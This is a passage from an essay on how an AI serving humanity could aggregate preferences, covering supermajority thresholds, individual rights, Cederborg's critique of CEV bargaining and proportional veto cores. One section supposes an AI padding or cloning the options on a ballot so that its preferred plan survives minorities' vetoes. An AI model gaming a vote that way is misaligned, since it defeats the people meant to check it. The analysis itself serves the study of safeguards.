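Part of McGann's reply still holds, because people can often use later votes to deal with the consequences of a decision they can't reverse. Barbera and Jackson's examples of such decisions include giving a faculty member tenure and declaring war. A parliament that has declared war can still vote to make peace and to pay pensions to the wounded. The fishers might likewise win compensation or new fishing grounds by trading their votes on other issues.

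A minority can bargain with its votes only if another faction needs them. If fishers are 10% of the population and the other 90% agree on nearly everything, no faction has a reason to bargain with the fishers, and they may keep losing even when every decision is reversible. Simple majority protects minorities through shifting coalitions, so it does little for a small group that always votes alone.

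## Can individual rights protect the people a supermajority outvotes?

A higher threshold reduces the number of people a supermajority can outvote, but it doesn't limit what the supermajority can do to them. Suppose an action would kill some people and give everyone else a benefit worth 40 minutes of life, about a millionth of a lifetime. Each opponent loses a million times what each supporter gains, so by the intensity formula the action raises the total if support exceeds 99.9999%. Among eight billion people, that threshold would still let the AI kill about 8,000.

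If a death counts for a billion times the benefit instead, the number falls to eight. Only unanimity brings it to zero, but unanimity also lets any one person block a new bus timetable. With a protected right, a group can forbid the AI to kill anyone, however many people agree, and still decide the timetable by vote.

People may need individual rights more against a group than against each other. Property law limits how much damage a neighbour's chimney can do, but Buchanan and Tullock thought legal systems define a person's rights against collective action much less sharply, so a group's decision can harm that person far more than any neighbour could.

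### People who want others to suffer

Thomas Cederborg argues that many proposals for an AI that does what humanity wants would leave individuals in great danger. His *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* starts with a bloc of 51% who agree about everything and would mildly like the AI to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. An AI that always picks the option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote would do so, even though the bloc hardly cares.

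Taking into account how strongly people feel can make matters worse. Suppose the AI scales everyone's preferences to have the same variance, so that nobody gains influence by using bigger numbers, and adds them up. An ordinary person likes about half of N options and dislikes the rest. After scaling, the gap between an option they like and one they dislike is 2. Cederborg's Bob likes exactly one option, and his gap is about √N. With more than about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options, Bob outweighs eight billion people who all dislike his choice. An AI deciding how to design its successor has more options than that.

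One version of CEV tries to protect minorities through bargaining. Each person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate over what the AI will do. They must negotiate as if the AI would pick one person at random and carry out that person's wishes if they failed to agree, although it never does so. This *random-dictator baseline* stops a 51% majority from insisting on something it only mildly wants, because it would face a 49% chance of losing everything if the negotiations failed.

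But it also gives great influence to anyone who sincerely wants to hurt others. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted Cederborg's criticism and gave an example. Suppose 1% of people want to create Hell for everyone but themselves, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. Count Heaven as 1, nothing as 0 and Hell as −100, and suppose the other 99% would all choose Heaven. If the talks fail, one of the 99% can expect

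$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01 .$$

That is slightly worse than nothing, so the 99% would do better to give up all their resources in return for a promise that nobody gets hurt.

In general, if a share f of people want to inflict a harm of size H, they can demand more from the rest as H grows, and the rest will give up everything once H reaches (1 − f)/f. For a group of one in a thousand, that takes a Hell 999 times as bad as Heaven is good.

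The outcome can be worse than losing every resource. Cederborg's fanatics believe that heretics deserve to suffer, so resources alone don't satisfy them. If the worst punishment an AI could devise has a utility of −10,000 for the 99%, their expected utility when talks fail is about −99. Delegates for the 99% would then accept a certain punishment almost as bad as the original Hell, and the fanatics would agree if they preferred a sure punishment to a small chance of a worse one.

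Yudkowsky called this more than enough reason to reject the random-dictator baseline. He added that anyone who wouldn't reliably notice the problem, possibly including himself, is "not reliably smart enough to implement CEV".

The fanatics' power comes from the default. Under a consent rule whose default is inaction, they can't get anyone tortured by refusing to agree. If the threshold is above 99%, the 1% can still block the release of the mosquito and demand concessions, but the others would concede no more than the release is worth to them. But changing the default doesn't restrain a group large enough to pass the threshold. Cederborg points out that removing the random baseline from the bargaining lets a solid majority do whatever it likes to everyone else.

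### Who decides what the AI wants for Steve

Cederborg traces all these failures to one cause, which he asks readers to consider from the position of Steve, an ordinary person among billions. The AI will adopt preferences about Steve, and Steve has practically no influence over which ones. A clever AI that wants to hurt him will find a way, perhaps through other people or things he cares about. Steve should therefore worry more about how the AI forms its preferences about him than about how it counts votes.

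Cederborg argues that no AI that simply does what a group wants can give Steve that influence. In his example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to go on liking it. Everyone else wants the AI to change him so that he stops liking it, and feels as strongly about it as he does. Nobody cares about autonomy in general or thinks the change would violate Dave's rights. An AI that does what the group wants will change Dave, but an AI that lets each person control which preferences about them it adopts will leave him alone. Cederborg concludes that the second AI is not carrying out humanity's extrapolated volition. He finds this unsurprising because groups and individuals are different kinds of things, and what a group wants can be bad for its members, much as a man who wants to upload his mind to a computer may be content for every cell in his body to die.

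His remedy is for the AI to count a preference about Steve only if the preference expresses concern for Steve's welfare or Steve would approve of counting it. The same rule protects everyone else. Heretics would not approve of counting a wish to torture them, so the fanatics can no longer use torture as a threat.

The deathists sincerely believe that death is good for people, so their wish for Steve to die might count as concern for his welfare. Similarly, some people who want to punish heretics think that punishment saves souls. To apply the welfare condition, the AI would need its own account of what is good for Steve, or it would have to accept Steve's. If it accepts Steve's, the condition adds little beyond his approval.

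The filter also does little about harm that nobody intends. The parents want the mosquito released because of malaria and aren't thinking about the fishers, so their preferences would pass the filter and the fishers would still lose the wetlands. Cederborg calls this kind of individual influence necessary but far from sufficient, and admits that many cases will be unclear.

Others have questioned how much the fanatics matter in practice. Perhaps nobody would still want eternal torture after learning more and thinking longer, or perhaps future minds could feel joy as intense as the worst suffering. If Hell were only as bad as Heaven is good, the 99% could expect 98% of Heaven's value to them without a deal, so the 1% could demand only about 2% of it. Cederborg replies that people in many cultures and periods have believed that heretics deserve eternal torture, so it would be reckless to assume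 that reflection would remove this belief from everyone. Even without fanatics, Steve would depend on other people's goodwill.

If the builders excluded fanatics, they would be choosing whose values count, and the people they excluded might fight the project. Cederborg's own rule also overrides someone. A person who thinks heretics must suffer will find any AI that spares them monstrous, so no compromise will satisfy both that person and the heretics. The builders therefore can't expect everyone to agree to a set of rights in advance, the way Buchanan and Tullock hoped people would agree to a constitution.

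### A list, a personal veto and a ballot with three answers

The simplest design is a fixed list of things the AI may not do: kill people, imprison them without trial or take away their vote. The AI checks every proposal against the list before anyone votes.

Another design gives each person a veto over what the AI does to them. This would protect Dave's knuckle-cracking even if nobody thought to include it in a list of rights. A personal veto works well for medicine, because the AI can treat one person without treating their neighbour. It works less well for a shared environment. If the AI introduces a new mosquito that bites a fisher, for example, it is unclear whether the AI has done something to the fisher.

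A ballot can also combine a majority vote with a veto. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, study a vote in which people can say yes, say no or veto. The group adopts the proposal when

$$X_{\text{veto}} = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad X_{\text{yes}} \ge k ,$$

where the Xs are the numbers of people who give each answer and k is the number of yes votes required. An ordinary no counts against the proposal without killing it.

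The advantage comes from how people use what they know. Suppose three health officers all want to release the mosquito if it is safe and keep it in the laboratory if it isn't. They think it is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and they consider both mistakes equally bad. Each runs a small trial that gives the right answer two times in three, and they can't compare results before voting. Under unanimity, an officer with a bad result knows that her vote matters only if the other two vote yes. Their yes votes would suggest that their trials went well, so she has a reason to doubt her own. In the model, she votes yes about a third of the time despite her bad result. With three answers available, she can say no without blocking the release, and the majority follows the evidence.

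Bouton and colleagues give a success rate of about 88% for unanimity and 100% for the ballot with a veto. These rates appear to be relative to the best the officers could do by pooling their results. Even when pooled, three unreliable trials can point to the wrong option, so the ballot with a veto picks the better option about 74% of the time and unanimity about 65%.

They prove that, in their main model, nobody does worse under the ballot with a veto than under unanimity, whatever they want and whatever evidence they have. There is also always some k at which the group makes the best use of its evidence. The United Nations Security Council uses a similar rule. A resolution needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto from the five permanent members, who can abstain to show disapproval without blocking it. Between 1946 and 1997, the Council passed 300 resolutions, more than a quarter of the total,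 without the explicit support of all five.

But the result doesn't solve unanimity's problem in a large population. Some people in the model prefer the status quo whatever the evidence shows, and they always use their veto. Even a tiny share of such people would block any proposal put to the whole world. Bouton and colleagues consider this the right decision because their standard is that a reform should harm nobody, so their ballot is a better form of unanimity.

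They also suggest adopting a proposal if a majority supports it and no more than f people strongly object. They conjecture, without proof, that this rule would use evidence as well as their main one. If f were 80 million, a few thousand outliers couldn't block the mosquito release. But the majority could then sacrifice up to 80 million people, and a fisher who only mildly opposed the release would have no reason to register a mild objection instead of a strong one. To stop people from exaggerating, someone would have to check whether a strong objection described a serious harm, which would require something like a list of rights.

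The differences are clearest in particular cases.

| Proposed action | Fixed list | Personal veto | Majority vote with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill 8,000 people for a small benefit to everyone else | Blocked if the list includes life | Blocked | Blocked by any victim |
| Change Dave's liking for cracking his knuckles | Blocked only if the list covers it | Blocked | Blocked if Dave vetoes it |
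| Cure ageing for those who want it | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked by any deathist |
| Release the mosquito despite one fisher's refusal | Depends on whether the list includes livelihoods | Depends on what counts as done to the fisher | Blocked |

A veto that people can use for any reason protects everybody, but it also lets any one person block a cure for a disease. A list of protected rights, or a veto that people can use only when a decision would violate their own rights, can allow the cure and still prevent a majority from having people killed, if someone defines the rights well.

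### Who writes the list and who interprets it

If the programmers write the list of rights, they get the kind of larger vote that Yudkowsky said they don't deserve. If a majority writes it, people may leave out rights that only a minority needs. For example, fishers would want to include access to fishing grounds, which most other people would never think of. Writing the list before anyone knows what the AI will propose only partly helps.

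Someone must decide what a written right means. The Fulcrum, summarising the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt, describes the US Bill of Rights as protecting individual liberties from temporary majorities, but notes that many of those rights have been ill-defined and unevenly protected for much of American history. The Supreme Court recognised a federal right to abortion in 1973 and withdrew it in 2022, although the text of the Constitution had not changed on that point.

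Courts usually settle such questions by voting. *Five to Four* (2014), an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, points out that a bare majority of judges often decides important questions about rights, and that scholars have given little thought to why it should. A right that 99% of humanity can't remove may therefore depend on one judge's vote. The AI's designers could require seven of nine judges to clear an action that might violate a right. That protects people when a bare majority misreads a right, but it also lets three judges block the malaria release, so the designers must again choose a threshold, this time for a panel.

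Leaving the interpretation to the AI would avoid a divided panel but create a worse problem. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that even a benevolent superintelligent authority dominates people if they have no effective way to contest its decisions. Rost uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of freedom, under which people are unfree if someone could interfere with them at will, even if that never happens. If the AI decides whether its own proposal violates the fishers' rights, and nobody can follow its reasoning, the fishers have only its goodwill to rely on. Rost notes that judging the AI by its record instead would still require people to be able to evaluate that record for themselves. An AI could reasonably help a panel by predicting harms, as long as people outside its control make the ruling.

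### Rights that are too broad

A short list of rights combined with near-unanimity deals well with the dilemma from the LessWrong discussion, because rights can limit a minority's power to block as well as a majority's power to harm. Suppose the threshold is 99% and everyone has a right not to be killed and a right to accept medical treatment. The 99% can't kill the other 1% for fun, and deathists can't keep the cure from people who want it, because accepting treatment isn't put to a vote.

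These examples are easy because they involve clear harms and personal choices. Most large actions affect many people slightly and without their permission. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Trivial Rights Infringements* (2016) describes someone backing a car out of a driveway, which sends a few exhaust particles into a neighbour's lungs. If the neighbour has a right against any unwanted intrusion on her body and refuses every offer of compensation, the driver has to stay at home.

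The example comes from a debate about self-ownership, the idea that people own their bodies as they own property. Sobel, in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, argues that very strong rights against every infringement would forbid mildly toxic pollution and the trivial risk from planes overhead. *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* adds the example of pollution that causes a small risk of minor skin irritation. Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2018) discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's argument that natural property rights would forbid even intrusions nobody could have foreseen.

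An AI acting globally would have this problem with nearly everything it did. Mosquitoes it released would bite people who never agreed to the release, and its power stations would warm somebody's river. Cederborg makes a similar point about a proposal to let delegates vote only for actions that make nobody worse off. In a population of billions, every action makes someone worse off, and so does inaction, so the delegates would have nothing to vote for. If each affected person can refuse, a broad list of rights has the same effect as a unanimity rule.

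Bleeding Heart Libertarians' 2018 essay argues that the paralysis critics describe comes from their conception of rights, not from self-ownership itself. In the essay's view, one person's rights end where other people's equal rights begin. One could argue on that basis that nobody has a right to be free of every exhaust particle, because such a right would leave nobody free to move. This is sensible, but an AI would still need another way to decide how much exhaust is too much.

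According to the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, Sobel suggests permitting a small infringement of rights for a modest social gain and requiring a larger gain for a larger infringement. The philosopher Mulkeen objects that this puts social utility above rights, when rights were meant to come first. The objection is serious if a large enough gain could justify any infringement. If a gain of ten million lifetimes would justify killing one person, an AI that serves eight billion people for centuries may well find such a gain.

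The designers could answer Mulkeen by allowing benefits to others to outweigh only small infringements. A fisher might have to tolerate a few extra insect bites if the release saves enough children, but no gain would justify killing the fisher. The designers would still have to decide whether losing a livelihood counts as a small infringement.

### Risk to everyone and certain harm to one person

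Suppose the new mosquito's bite has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a fatal allergic reaction in each person. If it spreads worldwide, we should expect about 8,000 people to die, the same number as in the first example. Yet giving everyone a tiny risk seems very different from choosing 8,000 people and killing them.

Lercher argues that imposing a risk doesn't always violate a right. On this account, responsibility requires at least negligence, so an event that doesn't result from negligence, recklessness or intention is an accident for which nobody is responsible. An AI that released the mosquito without field trials would be negligent, but one that ran careful trials and still caused a death might not be.

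A right to life is easier to apply to a single driver than to an AI that affects billions. A careful driver will probably never kill anyone. But if an AI's action exposes eight billion people to a one-in-a-million risk of death each, someone will almost certainly die. If the right forbids any action that will almost certainly kill somebody, it forbids many vaccination programmes as well as the mosquito.

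A better test is whether the action makes each person safer than they would be without it. Someone who lives where malaria kills one person in a thousand every year should gladly trade that risk for one in a million. Someone in Norway would take on the new risk and get almost no protection. The AI could pass this test for more people by using a mosquito that stays within malarial regions, if it could find such a design.

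Better predictions complicate the test. Suppose the AI can read everyone's genes and identify the 8,000 people whom a bite would kill. The action and the number of deaths are the same, but each of these people now faces near-certain death and has every reason to refuse. The AI shouldn't avoid learning who they are just to keep the release permissible. Once it knows, it can try to treat them first. If it can't protect them, it should not go ahead with the release, because they have a right to life, even though it might have gone ahead had it not known who they were.

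### When rights conflict

The parents can claim rights too. If the list includes a child's right to be saved from malaria and a fisher's right to keep a livelihood, it forbids both releasing the mosquito and withholding it.

The designers could avoid this by including only rights against what the AI does, not rights to its help. The AI could then always respect everyone's rights by doing nothing. But this repeats the unfairness that Rae found in unanimity, because the parents have no claim against inaction. Ranking life above livelihood favours the parents but gives the fishers little protection whenever a large project might save a life somewhere. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that no rule can always follow unanimous preferences and also give even two people the final say over one private matter each.

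A right to compensation would ease some conflicts. If the fishers can't stop the release but the AI must provide them with an equally good living elsewhere, the parents get their cure and nobody ends up destitute. But compensation can't help someone who has died, and it may not satisfy a fisher who values the wetlands for their own sake. A right to refuse is better suited to losses that the AI can't make good.

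### Rights that are too narrow

A list of rights short enough to avoid paralysis leaves a large majority free to do anything the list doesn't forbid. If it protects only life, bodily safety and the vote, then under a 99% threshold, 99% of people could still exclude the other 1% from good schools, take their land for reservoirs and give them none of the wealth that AI creates. The 1% could vote against these decisions but would be too few to block them.

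An AI that is good at finding ways around obstacles makes this worse. If the people it serves want to drive out a minority, the AI can look for methods that violate no listed right. It might move the jobs away, let the roads decay and offer everyone in the minority a free ticket to another country. Cederborg's filter would help because it excludes the wish to drive people out, so nobody has to foresee every method. But the AI would have to know why people supported each proposal, and people who wanted to be rid of their neighbours could claim they only wanted to save money on roads.

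Small losses can also accumulate. Suppose each new project reduces the fishers' income by 5%, too little to violate a right to a livelihood. After 20 projects, they have about 36% of their original income. The AI would need to compare the fishers' current income with what they originally earned, and treat a further 5% loss as a violation once the total loss became serious. Someone would still have to decide which losses to attribute to the AI, because fishing incomes also fall for other reasons.

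Some losses fall on a community as a whole. After the release, each fisher might keep a house, a boat and a decent income while the village empties because too few families stay to run a market or a school. No individual right forbids that outcome, although everyone who lived there may have voted against the release.

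## Should a minority's power to block grow with its size?

Suppose 900 people in a region of 1,000 accept the release of the new mosquito and 100 refuse it. The 100 might live all over the region and have unrelated, mild complaints. Or they might be the fishers, who all consider the release the worst plan because it would empty their village. A 90% threshold lets the AI go ahead in both cases. A 95% threshold would protect the fishers, but it would also let 100 people with mild complaints block the release.

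The *proportional veto core*, which Chooi and colleagues adapted for choosing group statements, would treat the two cases differently. The economist Hervé Moulin proposed it in 1981. A group with 10% of the population can rule out just under 10% of the options, the ones it likes least, and the core consists of the options that no group rules out. *Veto Core Consistent Preference Aggregation* (Kondratev and Ianovski, 2024) recommends it for decisions where some outcomes would be intolerable to part of the group, and cites studies that applied it to siting a wind farm and disposing of spent nuclear fuel.

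### How a group rules out its worst options

*Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) gives an example with 100 people and three options. We can take the options to be a wide release of the mosquito, a limited release that avoids the fishing grounds, and bed nets.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | Wide release | Limited release | Bed nets |
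| 40 people | Limited release | Bed nets | Wide release |

The wide release would win under simple majority. But the 40 make up more than a third of the people, so they can rule out one of the three options, and they rule out the wide release. All 100 prefer the limited release to bed nets, so together they rule out bed nets, which leaves the limited release.

The general condition is short in the form used by Micha and Kizilkaya (2026), in *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*. With n people and m options, a group T can rule out option a when

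$$\frac{|N_a(T)|}{m} < \frac{|T|}{n}.$$

Here N<sub>a</sub>(T) contains a and every option that at least one member of the group ranks below a. For the 40 people and the wide release, it contains only the wide release, which is one third of the options and so less than the group's 0.4 share of the people. If six of the 40 came to rank bed nets below the wide release, the other 34 could still rule out the wide release, but if seven did, the remaining 33 would be too few.

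This is why scattered opponents have little power. Each ranks different options below the release, so N<sub>a</sub>(T) grows quickly as more of them join the group.

*The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) shows that if a group can block an option without agreeing on what is better, every option can end up blocked. In its example, two people rank three options in opposite orders, a, b, c and c, b, a. The first rules out c and the second rules out a. Each also prefers something to b, so if they didn't have to agree on what was better, they could jointly rule out b as well, leaving nothing. Under Moulin's rule b survives, because there is no option that both prefer to it.

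The share of options a group can block must stay below its share of the people, or the groups together could rule out every option. Suppose there are ten groups, each with 10% of the people, and each likes a different tenth of the options least. If every group could rule out its full tenth, the AI would have no options left. Moulin proved that at least one option always remains if each group can block only slightly less than its full share.

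In the proof, people take turns striking out equal small portions of the menu, always from whatever they like least among what remains. The portions add up to slightly less than the whole menu, so at least one option survives. Suppose a group could rule out a surviving option. Its members would have used all their strikes on that option or on options they ranked below it, because it was always available to strike. By the condition above, those options make up a smaller share of the menu than the group's share of the people. The group's strikes would therefore have removed all of them, including the survivor, which is a contradiction.

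Moulin also proved that this is the most blocking power a rule can allow if it gives groups of equal size equal power and always leaves at least one option unblocked. Any such rule must leave every option in the proportional veto core unblocked.

Limiting the number of vetoes also weakens holdouts. Under unanimity, a single member can refuse plan after plan without losing anything. When vetoes are limited, a group that uses its share to threaten a plan it could live with may have to accept another that it strongly opposes.

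The default can lose its special status too. Dennis Mueller's voting by veto, a 1978 forerunner of Moulin's rule, has each person propose one plan and then adds the status quo to the list. Each person in turn strikes one item, leaving one. Under this rule, the parents could strike "do nothing", which partly answers Rae's complaint that unanimity protects people only from action.

### Adding what people can accept

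A ranking doesn't show which options a person could live with. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten people and eleven plans. Each person accepts nine of the first ten plans and refuses the other, which they rank last. This last-ranked plan is different for each person. Everyone also refuses the eleventh plan but ranks it second to last. With ten people and eleven options, each person can rule out one, so the first ten plans are all eliminated even though nine of the ten people accept each of them. The core contains only the eleventh plan, which nobody accepts.

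Dong and colleagues ask people how they value each option and whether they accept it. They use the answers to make a list of permitted options, which may include all of them or none, and someone later chooses from the list. Dong and colleagues give three reasons for leaving an option off: too few people accept it, it burdens a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option is available.

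An ordinary threshold deals with only the first of these. Dong and colleagues prove that threshold rules are the only rules that meet four conditions:

- Whether an option passes doesn't depend on what people think of the other options.
- Two options that everyone values equally get the same verdict.
- It doesn't matter which people accept an option, only how many.
- Winning another person's acceptance never makes an option fail.

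The proof is fairly intuitive. Under the first condition, whether an option passes depends only on who accepts it, and under the third, only on how many people do. The fourth means that if some number is enough, any larger number is too, so there is a cutoff. The second makes the cutoff the same for every option.

A rule that distinguishes the fishers from 100 scattered opponents has to break at least one of the four conditions, even though they all sound reasonable. The veto core breaks the first, since a group's power over the release depends on which other options are being considered.

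To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues propose the *disapproval veto core*. A group S can block an option c if it meets two conditions:

$$\frac{|N_c(S)|}{m} < \frac{|S|}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{nobody in } S \text{ accepts } c .$$

The first is Moulin's condition. The second stops people from helping to block something they could accept. If the AI offers 20 plans, the 100 fishers can block the one they all rank last, but the 100 scattered opponents can block the release only if more than 50 of them rank it last.

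Those 51 people don't have to know one another or object for the same reasons. They could block the release even if all 20 plans only slightly annoyed them, as long as this one annoyed them most. So the rule detects shared objections much better than severe ones.

The rule can identify a group responsible for each option it blocks. Dong and colleagues want this for accountability, but it could expose the fishers to their neighbours' anger, so perhaps only an auditor should see the names.

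The disapproval veto core doesn't require a minimum level of support for an option, and it would still permit the eleventh plan in the example. Dong and colleagues describe the rule as a game in which people get equal budgets to spend on excluding options. Doubling everyone's budget guarantees that at least half the people support any permitted option, but it also doubles every small group's power to exclude options. To guarantee 90% support, the designers would have to multiply budgets by ten, and then 1% of the people could rule out 10% of the options.

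Their preferred rule, the *approval-weighted veto core*, compares the group with the people who accept the option instead of with the whole population. If s<sub>c</sub> people accept option c, a group that refuses it can block it when

$$\frac{|N_c(S)|}{m} < \frac{|S|}{s_c}.$$

When 900 people accept the release, the 100 fishers count as one ninth rather than one tenth, so they can block their two worst plans out of 20. If more than half the people refuse an option, the right-hand side exceeds 1 and they can block it whatever else they think. An option that nobody accepts fails automatically.

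The next table gives the largest share of the menu that a united group can rule out when everyone else accepts every option. A group can approach the figures for the two cores but not reach them.

| Group's share of the people | 90% threshold | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted veto core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | nothing | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | nothing | 10% | 11% |
| 11% | everything | 11% | 12% |
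| 40% | everything | 40% | 67% |
| 51% | everything | 51% | everything |

A minority's power to block jumps from none to complete with one more percentage point under the 90% threshold, while it grows gradually under the other two rules.

The approval-weighted version also avoids an odd result in which extra opposition helps a plan. Suppose 51 of 1,000 people refuse a plan and rank it last out of 20. Under the disapproval veto core they can block it, because they are 5.1% of the population and blocking takes more than one twentieth, or 5%. If 20 more people join who also refuse the plan but rank a different one last, the original 51 become exactly 5% of the population and can no longer block it. Under the approval-weighted rule the newcomers change nothing, because the number of people who accept the plan stays the same.

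A guarantee of 50% support is low for an AI that needs near-unanimity. Dong and colleagues leave open whether a natural rule could combine proportional power for small groups with a threshold of two thirds. The designers could instead apply two tests, requiring 90% acceptance and excluding any plan the approval-weighted rule blocks. More plans would fail, and sometimes none would pass, as in the example with ten people and eleven plans, where the approval-weighted rule alone permits nothing. Dong and colleagues grant that permitting the ten popular plans would also be defensible for people who want less protection for minorities.

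Their third reason, that a better option is available, is harder to apply safely. They compare options in pairs. A person counts for an option if they accept it and refuse the other, or if they refuse both but prefer it. Anyone who accepts both isn't counted. Suppose the options include handing out leaflets about malaria, which nobody minds. All 100 fishers accept the leaflets and refuse the release, while the 900 townspeople accept both and so aren't counted, however strongly they prefer the release. The leaflets win by 100 to zero. Adding a harmless and nearly useless plan could therefore keep an AI from doing anything controversial.

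### How often the rules go wrong

Dong and colleagues tested these rules on five datasets. The first came from CoVal, whose participants ranked AI answers and could also mark them as unacceptable. It contained 319 prompts on which someone had rejected an answer this way. The researchers also generated 600 artificial elections, each with 50 voters and five options, and took nine elections from political surveys.

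The other two sets had many more options. In 60 elections about who should receive a donated kidney, the voters were 301 people who had said how much eight features of a patient mattered to them, and the options were 100 invented patients. The last 60 elections used the Moral Machine, an online experiment about what self-driving cars should do in unavoidable accidents. Each of 137 countries cast one vote, based on its residents' answers, on 100 randomly generated policies.

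For each rule, Dong and colleagues counted the elections in which it permitted at least one option with a given fault.

| Data | Elections | Majority threshold permits an option that a minority could block | Disapproval veto core permits an option that fewer than half accept | Approval-weighted veto core does either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 50 | 52 | 0 |
| Artificial | 600 | 115 | 347 | 0 |
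| Political | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Kidney | 60 | 37 | 60 | 0 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

"Could block" means under the disapproval veto core. The proofs guarantee the zeros in the last column, so the useful finding is how often the other rules fail. In a typical political election, the least popular option that the disapproval veto core permitted had the support of 4% of voters. Adding up how much people value each option didn't reliably protect minorities either. One such rule permitted options whose average value exceeded the average minimum people would accept. In 27 of the 60 kidney elections, it let through an option that a minority could block.

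These results support combining minority protection with a support requirement, but they are less informative about high thresholds, because Dong and colleagues compared the veto rules with a 50% threshold, not 90%. When there are four options, the disapproval veto core lets a group block an option only if it includes more than 25% of the people, so a 75% threshold would have removed all 50 failures in the CoVal data. In general, with m options, the disapproval veto core adds nothing to a threshold of (m − 1)/m or more, the same fraction that Greenberg found for preventing voting cycles. If the threshold is 90%, the veto core matters only when there are more than ten options.

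The data are also a limited guide to real minorities. Many voters in the political surveys ranked only their favourites, and Dong and colleagues recommend also asking people about their least favourite options. In the Moral Machine data, each country counts as a single vote, so minorities within a country are not visible.

Dong and colleagues assume that everyone answers honestly. Under the approval-weighted rule, a fisher can gain by refusing a plan they could accept, because refusing lets them help block it and reduces the number of people on the other side. Ianovski and Kondratev prove that a person who judges the core by its worst remaining option can quickly find a lie that benefits them, if one exists. Lying still has limited effects, because 100 fishers who refuse every plan can block at most about a ninth of the menu when everyone else accepts everything.

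### Whoever writes the menu can weaken the veto

An AI that proposes the plans controls what the fishers can use their vetoes on. Suppose it adds 20 terrible plans to the original 20, such as spraying the whole region with a banned pesticide. Under the disapproval veto core, the fishers can now block three plans out of 40 instead of one out of 20, but all three will be new ones. They can't block the release because it is no longer near the bottom of their list.

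Kondratev and Ianovski prove that adding enough plans that everybody ranks last takes away the power to block from every group smaller than the whole population. For 20 plans and 1,000 people, 19,980 extra plans are enough. No human committee would read a list that long, but an AI could easily write one and predict how everybody would rank it.

They also describe a rule that resists this, called *veto by consumption*. Every option starts at the same size, and all voters eat away at their least favourite remaining option at the same speed. The last option left wins. If everyone ranks the pesticide plans last, everyone eats those first, and the contest then continues as it would have without them.

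This defence works only against plans that everyone hates. The AI could instead add 20 plans to drain the wetlands, which the townspeople wouldn't mind. The fishers would have to use up their vetoes on those plans by themselves.

Copying an option causes a similar problem. *Cloning in Elections* (2014) examines a simpler rule, under which each person votes against one option and the option with the fewest votes against it wins. If 100 people rank an option last, making 101 near-identical copies guarantees that at least one copy gets no votes against it. The veto core is also vulnerable to copying. If the AI replaces the wide release with ten versions that differ only in the starting date, the menu grows to 29 plans. The fishers can block two of the ten versions under the disapproval veto core, and the other eight survive.

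One remedy is to give options weights, so that ten copies together count as much as one original. Chooi and colleagues do this for statements written by a language model, weighting each statement by the probability that the model would produce it. A group can then rule out a share of the total weight. They point out that people must find the weights broadly acceptable, because the weights determine who can block what. They suggest using a politically moderate model, or asking the model to write from the point of view of randomly chosen residents.

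The second suggestion may not protect the fishers, even though it sounds fair, because most residents aren't fishers. If 60% of the plans written this way involve a wide release, the fishers can rule out only the worst sixth of those. The veto core protects a group only from the options that are worst for it, so a group that makes up 10% of residents is safe only if less than 10% of the options would hurt it badly.

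Weighting by volume avoids relying on a model's habits. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) treats each possible way for an AI to behave as a point in a geometric space, and lets x% of the people veto x% of the space's volume. Two nearly identical policies are neighboring points in this space, so listing both adds no volume. But the volumes still depend on how someone describes the AI's actions. If an AI can only release or wait, half of the possible mixtures of the two release more than half the time. If the designers list "release in the morning" and "release in the evening" as separate actions, that share rises to three quarters, although nothing about the world has changed.

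A long menu isn't harmful in itself. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of options in their artificial elections from five to 50, the approval-weighted rule still permitted between 27 and 30% of them. But they generated those options at random, which an AI trying to get its plan passed would not do. It is probably safest to have a separate body assemble the menu, with the fishers writing some of the plans, and to fix the weights before anyone sees how people rank the plans.

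### Very small groups and single people

In a vote of all humanity, even a united community may be too small to block anything. If 100,000 people fish the wetlands, they are about one in 80,000 people worldwide. They could rule out a plan under the disapproval veto core only if the menu had more than 80,000 equally weighted plans. In a vote of the region alone, they might be 10% of voters. Who gets to vote therefore matters more to the fishers than which veto rule is used. Weighting votes by stake, as Farzulla proposes, would help them if people could agree on the stakes.

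When the power to block grows with a group's size, a single person in a large population has almost none. An AI's plan might kill 8,000 people for a small benefit to everyone else. Those people are only one in a million of the world's population, so they couldn't block the plan if there were 20 to choose from. A right to life would protect them, and the AI couldn't weaken that right by adding worse plans.

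The veto core can protect things that a list of rights leaves out. The fishers could block the release because it would empty their village, without having to persuade a court that they have a right to keep the village. Nobody has to name them as a protected group in advance either. Chooi and colleagues contrast this with online discussion platforms that look for statements with support in every cluster of users, and so protect only the clusters their software has identified.

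Small losses can add up over a series of projects under the veto core too. Micha and Kizilkaya study rankings, which could represent the order in which the AI carries out its projects. They show that a group that can keep each of several projects from coming too early may still be unable to stop several of them from coming early together. They then prove that there is always a ranking that limits how many jointly opposed projects come near the top. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) similarly extends the veto core to elections that choose a fixed number of options at once, so that a large enough group can keep out several members of a set it opposes.

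Rights and proportional vetoes work better together if the AI applies the rights first. Suppose five of the 20 plans would violate someone's rights, and the fishers rank one of those five last and the wide release just above it. If all 20 plans remain, the fishers have to use their only veto under the disapproval veto core on the plan that violates rights. If the AI removes the five first, the fishers can still veto one of the remaining 15 plans, including the wide release.

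## How should the threshold rise with the stakes?

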